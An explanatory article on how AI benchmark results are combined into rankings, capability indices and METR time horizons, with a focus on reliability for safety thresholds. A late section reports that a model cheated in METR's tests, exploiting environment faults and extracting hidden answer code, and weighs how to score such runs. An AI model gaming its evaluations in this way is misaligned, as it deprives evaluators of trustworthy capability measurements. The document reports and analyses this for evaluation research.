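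Mean win rate, a common measure on leaderboards, always gives the same ranking as Borda, so adding a model can likewise reverse the order of two others. In an example from Gordienko and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 on world history until they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already there. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of it overall. The team found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

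These failures are not special to the two rules. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of the following conditions. In terms of models and benchmarks, they are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
- It produces a complete overall ranking without cycles (social ordering).
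- A model that ranks above another on every benchmark also ranks above it overall (weak Pareto).
- The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each benchmark, not on where any other model stands (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single benchmark settles the overall order whatever the results on the others (non-dictatorship).

Pairwise majority can produce cycles, and Borda violates independence, meaning that adding a model to the list can change the order of two others. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the weighted mean of unstandardised scores, because the mean uses more than rankings. Adding a model can't change the order of two others, since their averages stay the same. However, the mean assumes that scores on different tasks are in comparable units.

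### Replies to Arrow

An evaluator can choose the voting rule whose defects do the least harm. *Vote'n'Rank* offers eight rules. Rofin and colleagues tested several of them on GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. They started with two systems and added others at random until all 30 were included. Under Borda, the added systems changed the order of the original pair about 8 times on average. Under Copeland's rule, which ranks each system by its pairwise wins minus its pairwise losses, this happened about 3 times, but more systems were left tied.

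Different rules for combining the same task scores can give quite different answers about whether AI systems outperform people. GLUE includes a human baseline, which rose by up to 13 places in the ranking when Rofin and colleagues replaced the mean with other rules. Under plurality, which counts only first places, humans came second because they had the best score on several tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues reply more hopefully that, although Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, real benchmarks may never produce the ones that cause trouble. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged on a line, say from smallest to largest, so that performance on each measure peaks at one point and gets steadily worse on either side. For example, speed might favour the smallest model and accuracy a larger one. If rankings are single-peaked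 and the number of measures is odd, pairwise majority gives a consistent order and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

The team also studied two other patterns that prevent cycles. In the first, every set of models can be split into two groups so that each measure ranks one whole group above the other, though the higher group may differ between measures. In the second, any two measures order at most one pair of models differently.

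They checked for the three patterns in 3,486 combinations of models and measures from MMLU. At least one pattern held in every subject for 46.5% of the combinations. Many of these were easy cases, in which the measures nearly agree and are not very difficult to combine. For example, four of the measures were accuracy measures that differ mainly in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. Of the combinations that contained only those measures, 99% were single-peaked in every subject, compared with 33% of those that also included speed or length of output.

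However, consistent rankings are more common than the conditions suggest. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, pairwise majority avoided cycles in 81% of cases. Most of the sets contained only three to five models, though, and cycles become more likely as models are added.

If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. This is less satisfying than naming a winner, but it lets the evaluator avoid implying an order that the results don't support. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist.

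Zhang and Hardt are less optimistic about combining varied tasks, whether by averaging scores or by combining rankings. They measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree about the order of the models (diversity) and how much the overall order moves under irrelevant changes (sensitivity). *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), a software package for such tests, gives the examples of adding weak models and altering a metric in a way that should not matter. On seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive.

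If the models rank in the same order on every task, changing the weights of the tasks cannot change the overall ranking, but most of the tasks are unnecessary. If the rankings differ between tasks, the tasks provide more information, but small decisions about how to combine them can change the overall ranking.

Rankings also can't show whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, whichever voting rule produces them, so judging this requires the scores. The top model may succeed at 5% of the tasks or at 95%, and if every model becomes twice as capable, the ranking stays the same.

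### Why pool benchmarks at all

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) argues that, despite these problems, relying on one good benchmark would usually be worse than combining several. Its analysis covers 29,923 runs by 54 models, using 13 different harnesses, on nine benchmarks of tasks that models perform with tools, such as navigating websites and writing software.

The team defines the reliability of a ranking as the share of the variation in models' measured performance that reflects lasting differences between the models. If the number of harnesses is fixed, we can write their formula as

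R = M / (M + H + B/b + T/N).

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. H is the variance from how well models happen to suit a particular harness, and B is the variance from how well they happen to suit a particular benchmark. T is the variation from task to task, b is the number of benchmarks, and N is the total number of tasks.

The formula shows why a bigger benchmark may not help. Raising N shrinks only the last term and leaves H and B unchanged. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a single benchmark would rise by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web navigation, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks instead raises b, which shrinks the B term. The team projects that reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine.

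Pooling can also save money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

This doesn't contradict Zhang and Hardt, who ask whether a benchmark's ranking survives small changes to that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues ask whether the ranking would hold on other benchmarks of the same general kind. A narrow benchmark can do well on the first question and badly on the second, since it may give a very stable ranking of an ability that few people care about.

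The results also give limited support to the plain average. The team estimated each model's general performance with a statistical model that adjusts for harnesses and benchmarks. On four outside benchmarks, these estimates agreed with the observed order much better than the average scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46), although each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models. Hardy and colleagues also warn that reliable rankings do not imply reliable scores. They found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which is a problem for capability thresholds based on absolute scores.

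### Counting the same benchmark five times

Pooling brings back the problem of hidden weights, because a large pool is likely to contain near-duplicates. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured this effect using scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They added four exact copies of one benchmark, recalculated the ranking, and repeated this for eight different benchmarks.

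The copies contain no new information, so an ideal method would leave every model's rank unchanged. With a plain average of standardised scores, models moved by 5.91 places on average. When Lin and Lin fitted a curve to each benchmark to allow for its difficulty, an approach that resembles the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average movement fell to 1.95 places. Their own method added weights that shrink when benchmarks have similar descriptions, which reduced the average movement to 0.63 places. Some models still moved a long way, one by 44 places.

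A benchmark and its exact copies split the weight of a single entry, so if there are four copies, each of the five entries gets a fifth. But developers rarely report every benchmark, and only about 10% of the possible scores in this collection exist. If a model has scores on only two of the five entries, the benchmark counts for two fifths of its intended weight, compared with the full weight for a model that has all five.

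When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had scores on the copies, Lin and Lin's weighting did slightly worse than equal weights, with models moving 0.76 places in the ranking rather than 0.68. Lin and Lin reduced the movement to 0.15 places by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it had scores. The test used artificial copies, and the weights did not clearly improve predictions of how models rank on benchmarks left out of the calculation. The weights are useful because they make a ranking harder to distort by repeating benchmarks, but there is little evidence that they make it more accurate.

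Many evaluators avoid duplication by choosing a small set of benchmarks by hand. The best-known example is probably the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that compares AI models, which combines selected benchmarks with fixed weights for each category. This makes the weighting visible, but the selection leaves out evidence. Lin and Lin compared ten benchmarks from version 3.0 of the index with their own full collection, using the same models. The average rank correlation with benchmarks left out of the calculation was 0.804 for the ten and 0.839 for the full collection. The gain is modest, and in a related test it was no longer statistically significant after they removed benchmarks with unresolved differences in how developers had run them.

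A hand-picked index also changes meaning when its makers replace some of its benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 90, 80 and 70 on three benchmarks, for an average of 80. The makers then replace the first benchmark, which has become too easy, with a harder one on which the model scores 45. Its average falls to 65, though the model is the same. Scores from two versions of an index are not comparable unless someone rescores the old models under the new version.

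Lin and Lin also used Artificial Analysis data to test how well a model's results on some benchmarks predict its result on another. Using scores on 14 benchmarks, they hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. The predicted order of the models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real one. When they removed the effect of each model's general level, leaving only its particular strengths and weaknesses, the correlation fell to 0.48. A model's other results therefore predict roughly where it will rank on a new test, but they predict much less reliably whether it will be unusually good at that test for its general level.

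## One capability scale fitted to many benchmarks

If a model's results on some benchmarks roughly predict its rank on others, a single underlying ability may explain most of the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an attempt to measure that ability. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, rather than averaging the scores. The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

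### The curve behind the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ is S-shaped and turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

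Take a model with a capability of 150 and two benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, an easy one with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 160. The predicted scores are

easy: σ(0.1 × 20) = σ(2) = 88%

hard: σ(0.1 × (−10)) = σ(−1) = 27%.

The two benchmarks are invented, but the results are close to real ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 has an index value of 150. Epoch AI lists the model's scores as 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath.

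A model with a capability of 160 should score 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. The same ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 7 percentage points to the easy benchmark's score and 23 to the hard one's. An average of raw scores would treat these as very different amounts of progress.

The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can tell apart. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar capability near its own level, but it gives little information about models far above or below that level.

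### Fitting the scale to a mostly empty table

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used consistent set-ups, and the rest came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. The team left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

From these scores they estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes simultaneously. The fitting program minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. It doesn't use the models' release dates or how much computing power went into them. The estimated capabilities still rise over time, which is mild evidence in the method's favour.

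The scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so someone has to choose them. If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, C − D stays the same, and so does every prediction. The predictions also stay the same if we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve all the slopes. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the gap between them goes from 0.84 to about 20.

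Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

Only differences between models' scores can carry meaning, and even those depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve. Percentages change with the choice of scale. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 16% higher than GPT-5's 150, but on the paper's scale the same gap would make its number about 38% higher, so the 16% doesn't measure how much more capable Fable 5.2 is.

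Epoch recently changed how it fits the curve. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each model, from which Epoch can calculate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities depend on the statistical model behind the index being right, including its assumption that there is a single capability to compare. Epoch fixes the values of the two anchor models, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

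### Comparing models that took different tests

Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath. The raw scores look similar, but Llama 2-7B scores 98 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. The index can compare them because some models have scores on more than one benchmark, which links GSM8K to FrontierMath. For example, GPT-4 has scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-5 has scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath.

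The same links let Epoch replace benchmarks that have become too easy. Replacing an easy benchmark with a harder one lowers a plain average even if the models stay the same. The fitted scale gives the new benchmark a higher difficulty, so a low score on it doesn't mean the models got worse. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the current index, from tests that early language models failed to ones that are still hard.

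Some links between benchmarks are weak, though. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Near the top or bottom of the curve, a large change in capability barely moves the score, so these two results are poor evidence of how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is. The fit has to rely on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which is sensible partly for this reason.

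New benchmarks have the same problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest ones, on which few models had yet scored well. The curve also never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch enters a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 99% to one 22 points above. The full fit allows for noise and uses the model's other scores, so using 99% instead should change the index by much less than 11 points. But Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on the choice of cut-off.

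Because Epoch fits all the values together, a model's index can also change when Epoch adds results for other models. Astra's index was 166 in an earlier Epoch analysis and 169 by November. A policy that cites an index value should therefore include the date of the fit.

### One ability or several

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They used one anyway because it was the simplest thing to try, and they wanted to see how well it would work.

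A single capability scale predicts benchmark scores quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81% of the variation in actual scores on average (R² = 0.81), and on those with more than 25 scores, for 71%. The curve was fitted to these same scores, so it would probably do worse on new ones. In other data, covering 156 models and 10 benchmarks, one general factor accounts for 75% of the variance, close to the 76% that Sha and Zhao found for the first direction on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

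But these percentages depend on how much averaging has already taken place. In Harbor-Index, a suite with several benchmarks, the first component explains 67.1% of the variance across benchmarks but only 32.0% across individual tasks. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and averaging hides whatever is peculiar to each task. Suppose that 32% of the variance on every task comes from a common ability and the remaining 68% is independent from task to task. In the average of ten such tasks, the independent part shrinks to a tenth, and the common ability's share rises to

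0.32 / (0.32 + 0.068) = 82%.

A high percentage at the benchmark level can therefore coexist with a lot of variation in results on individual tasks. Some of that variation is luck, since a single task gives a noisy result. The rest could be real differences in skill, but we can't work out how much is due to each from the two percentages alone.

The fitted curve's errors vary by developer, which is the clearest evidence that they reflect real differences and not only noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability value predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Their caution seems right, because the pattern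 comes from two benchmarks.

Greg Burnham's separate analysis, which Ho and colleagues discuss, makes the pattern more convincing. He applied principal component analysis to essentially the same data and found that two components explained most of the variance. The first was roughly the general capability that the index measures. He named the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

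A second component matters more when scores are missing. If Epoch had tested a Claude model mainly on coding, some of its Claudiness would be counted as general capability and its fitted score would be too high. With mostly visual tests, the score would be too low. The formula has no term for the second component, and the probability that one model beats another doesn't account for it either.

The general factor may also change over time, because the benchmarks do. The older ones in Ho and colleagues' collection include LAMBADA (2016) and WinoGrande (2019), which test language and common sense. Those from 2025 include Terminal Bench and GSO-Bench, which test command-line work and making software run faster. A ten-point difference near the bottom of the scale therefore mostly reflects a different kind of ability than a ten-point difference near the top.

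This complicates claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that growth at the frontier nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Soon afterwards, developers released models trained to reason step by step, which many of the newer benchmarks reward. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from a shift in what the benchmarks test. The method for detecting accelerations also reported one in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none. Time horizons, which express capability as the length of task a model can complete, show a similar acceleration in 2024. This gives the finding some support, although time horizons also come from software tasks and might share the same bias.

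A factor drawn from benchmarks may not measure capability in the ordinary sense, a question psychologists would call construct validity. A strong general factor shows that scores move together, which could happen because models are becoming more able or because developers are tuning all their models to the same popular tests. Epoch AI accepts that such tuning can inflate the index for some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do more of it. If so, the index may understate how far these models trail closed ones.

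### Missing the one capability that matters

For safety, the index's greatest weakness is its shortage of cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index contains almost none. Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate index for cyber capabilities. An early version of Mythos Preview, the model that later completed AISI's simulated network attack, has a score on this cyber index but not on the general one.

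A good general index probably predicts cyber capability on average, but it can still be wrong about individual models. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.9, which would be very high. Among models with the same index value, the standard deviation of cyber capability would still be √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of what it is among all models. Suppose also that a model's index value predicts it will fall short of a dangerous threshold by half the standard deviation among all models. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a one in eight chance that the model is above the threshold.

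Errors of this size hardly matter to someone choosing an assistant, since they roughly cancel out over many uses. But an evaluator who clears eight such models can expect one of them to be over the threshold. Developers also specialise models deliberately, and a company that trains one for security work is producing the kind of exception that the general index misses. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field.

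Even the leading general models have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares Epoch's values for two of them:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads the general index, but its value there lies between a record 170 for mathematics and a lower value for software. Its lead would therefore be a poor reason to test it first for a harm that depends on writing software.

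To compute a value for one field, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in that field. This is a good way to find a model's relative strengths, but Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore never appear specialised, even if they are. The rescaling also makes every field seem to advance at the same overall pace, so these indices cannot show whether cyber capabilities are growing faster than mathematical ones.

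### A scale without a natural unit

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The objection is that capability, unlike length or weight, has no natural unit, and that nothing in the benchmark scores makes the two rises equal.

A little algebra shows the problem. Replace each capability C with c = e^C and each difficulty D with d = e^D. The formula becomes

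score = 1 / (1 + (d/c)^α),

which gives exactly the same prediction for every model on every benchmark. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the two steps are about the same size (0.49 and 0.56). On the new scale the three models are at 5.0, 8.1 and 14.2, and the second step is about twice as large as the first. Steady progress on one scale is accelerating progress on the other, and the data fit both equally well. The order of the models is the same on both.

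One advantage of the original scale is that, on any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer, score/(1 − score), by the same factor, e^α. The factor varies by benchmark, so ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML. A point describes performance on test questions and doesn't show how much more a model can do for a scientist or a burglar.

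Epoch's reply is to translate the scale into something more familiar. Ho and colleagues compared capability values with time horizons, which state how long a task takes people if a model completes it at a given success rate. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula takes a score on the paper's scale and gives the time horizon in minutes. It puts GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and GPT-5 at about 3 hours. The fit is good, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high R² is easy to get. When Epoch launched the public index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

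This makes the numbers much easier to interpret, because "can handle tasks twice as long" means more to most people than "five points higher". It doesn't answer the objection, however. Equal steps on the index multiply the horizon, so a step that takes a weak model from 4 minutes to 8 takes a stronger one from 4 hours to 8. The index and hours of work therefore can't both be linear in capability, and the correlation doesn't help decide between them.

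The translation also becomes less reliable as models improve. For Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5, it would imply a horizon of very roughly a hundred hours, far beyond the horizons of the models that Ho and colleagues used to fit the formula. Outsiders also sometimes lack exact index values to translate. Anthropic now publishes values from its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks, but only as points on a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* therefore uses values read off the chart to estimate time horizons.

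## Reducing a suite to a task length or difficulty level

A time horizon is measured in hours, so readers don't have to translate it from an index. The best-known time horizons come from METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. METR first reduced a suite to a task length in a March 2024 protocol for measuring whether a model could carry out harmful tasks from start to finish on its own.

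### Adding up seven levels

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each step up multiplies those limits by four. Level 3 covers about one to four hours, long enough to build a phishing site with a plausible address and login page. Level 6 covers 64 to 256 hours, with the example of finding a weakness in a network, writing a worm that exploits it and turning the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers.

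The evaluator averages the runs of each task to get its success rate, then averages the success rates within each level. The sum of the seven averages is L, and the model's horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

If a model completes every task in levels 0, 1 and 2 and none above, L is 3 and H is 64 minutes, which is about where level 3 begins. A real model's success rate falls gradually over several levels, and H is then the length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones. The formula assumes that the model can do every task under a minute and none over 256 hours.

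METR could have reported the share of tasks completed, but that share, like an average over benchmarks, changes whenever someone adds tasks. With ten tasks at each level, the model above completes 30 out of 70, or 43%. If the evaluator adds 30 month-long tasks, the share falls to 30%, but L stays at 3 because each level keeps the same weight however many tasks it contains. A developer can then improve the suite without renegotiating every threshold that depends on the score. This works only if the new tasks are, on average, as hard for the model as the old ones in the same level.

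METR also wanted the score to be continuous and evenly spaced. A continuous score, like partial credit, gives some warning before a model crosses a threshold. Even spacing would help developers predict how much the score will rise if they train the next model with more computing power. But METR acknowledged that it had not tested whether the score rises smoothly with computing power. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any measure of AI capability has equal steps, and the objection to Epoch's scale applies here too.

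### Two profiles with similar scores

To show how the formula behaves, METR calculated it for four invented models. Two of them have the following success rates:

| Level | Human time | Profile 1 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
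| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| | L | 3.34 | 3.70 |
| | H | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

Both models complete half of the tasks that take a few hours, so their horizons are fairly close, about an hour apart. But someone who needs a success rate of at least 80% could give profile 1 tasks of up to an hour and profile 4 only tasks of a few minutes. With a cut-off of 10%, profile 1 reaches day-long tasks and profile 4 reaches month-long ones. Those are the longest in the suite, so profile 4 might be able to complete longer ones too. Profile 1 would make the better assistant, but profile 4 should worry a safety evaluator much more than the difference in horizons suggests.

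METR tells evaluators to assume that profile 4's score is misleading. A model that can complete a fifth of month-long projects should not fail three in ten tasks that take several minutes, so something is probably wrong with the test. A fault in the harness may be making the model fail easy tasks. If it would otherwise complete everything up to level 3, L would be 4.9 and the horizon about 15 hours. Alternatively, the model may have memorised solutions to the longest tasks. Without its successes in the top two levels, the horizon would be 1.4 hours. Memorisation is a concern here because METR's suite had only one or two tasks in those levels.

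The formula can't distinguish between these explanations, so METR wants someone to read the records of failed runs and find out what went wrong. It also wants evaluators to check that success approaches 100% on easier tasks and that a few tasks don't dominate the score. If these checks don't explain the odd profile, it may be real, and the evaluator should publish the seven success rates alongside H.

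### From levels to a curve

A year later, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and its accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), replaced the seven levels with a curve. The paper defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

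METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it gets the number. For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original study.) Finally, it fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. We can write the curve as

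success rate = σ(β · log₂(h/t)),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. This is the curve behind Epoch's index, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. It also gives the 80% horizon, the length at which the predicted rate is 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. These two figures imply that the model's odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles. Because the odds fall so gradually, a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon a lot.

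Reporting both the 50% and 80% horizons would have shown how the two invented models differ. If we fit the curve to their success rates, using METR's typical task length for each level, the 50% horizons are about 1.7 hours for profile 1 and 3 hours for profile 4, close to the values of H. The 80% horizons are about 36 minutes for profile 1 and 7 minutes for profile 4, so the order reverses.

The curve gives a task length for any success rate, but these lengths become unreliable near 0% and 100%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the curve reaches 10% at about 200 hours. The longest tasks in the original suite took people about 16 hours, so the 200-hour figure is extrapolated from the curve's assumed shape. At the high end, METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

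A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which kind of task the model can do may therefore get much better results than they would expect from the horizon. Repeated attempts will probably not help on the tasks it always failed.

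### A cut-off chosen in advance

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, proposes a similar method for evaluations of security risks. The evaluator groups tasks by difficulty, which need not be measured in human time, and calculates the success rate at each level. The results usually form a curve that starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. The evaluator chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and reports the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. Irregular admits that this discards information, but argues that decision-makers often need one clear number.

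The method suits the question of how hard a task a model can sometimes complete. It would separate the two invented models by putting profile 1 at day-long tasks and profile 4 beyond the end of the suite. Failures on easy tasks don't lower the result, so a model can't appear safe just because it is unreliable at them. The right cut-off depends on the threat model.

A low cut-off is hard to measure. If the hardest level has one task and the evaluator runs it six times, a model with a true success rate of 10% will fail all six runs 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Even with 20 runs, it would fail every one 12% of the time. When successes are rare, a single memorised task or grader fault can also change the result. METR gave similar reasons for averaging success rates in its 2024 formula rather than taking the best result.

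The curve may also cross the cut-off more than once. Another of METR's invented models succeeds on 80% of tasks in level 4, 5% in level 5 and 10% in level 6. With a 10% cut-off, the first crossing places this model below level 5, but the hardest level where it meets the cut-off is level 6. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger should use the hardest level where the model meets the cut-off, unless the result there is a fluke.

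### Three horizons for one model

All these methods depend on deciding which runs succeeded, which can be hard. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

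The model's 50% horizon depends on how METR scores the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest value puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Discarding the runs, which may seem the most neutral choice, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

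Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The highest figure may be much too high, because it counts cheated runs as successes and so assumes that the model could have completed those tasks honestly. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants working software, because a program that passes its tests without working is useless. For someone assessing cyber risk, finding a way round the test is evidence of a relevant skill, but it doesn't show that the model can do the original task. The best remedy would be to close the loophole and run the task again.

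METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. This was reasonable, but the time horizon therefore contributed little to the judgement it was supposed to inform.

### Models that outgrow the suite

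Two of the three values have another problem. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite behind it. To find the point where success falls to 50%, an evaluator needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it hard to set an upper limit on its ability. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

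The obvious solution is to add longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for recent models. It also changed the estimates for models that METR had already tested, mainly because the tasks were different and partly because results vary by chance between runs. A horizon, like H, should in theory stay the same when tasks are added, but as with an index, only horizons from the same version can safely be compared.

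Long tasks are expensive to build, and people have to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes. They are also harder to grade, since a large project rarely has one correct result that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, came out in November. It added tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

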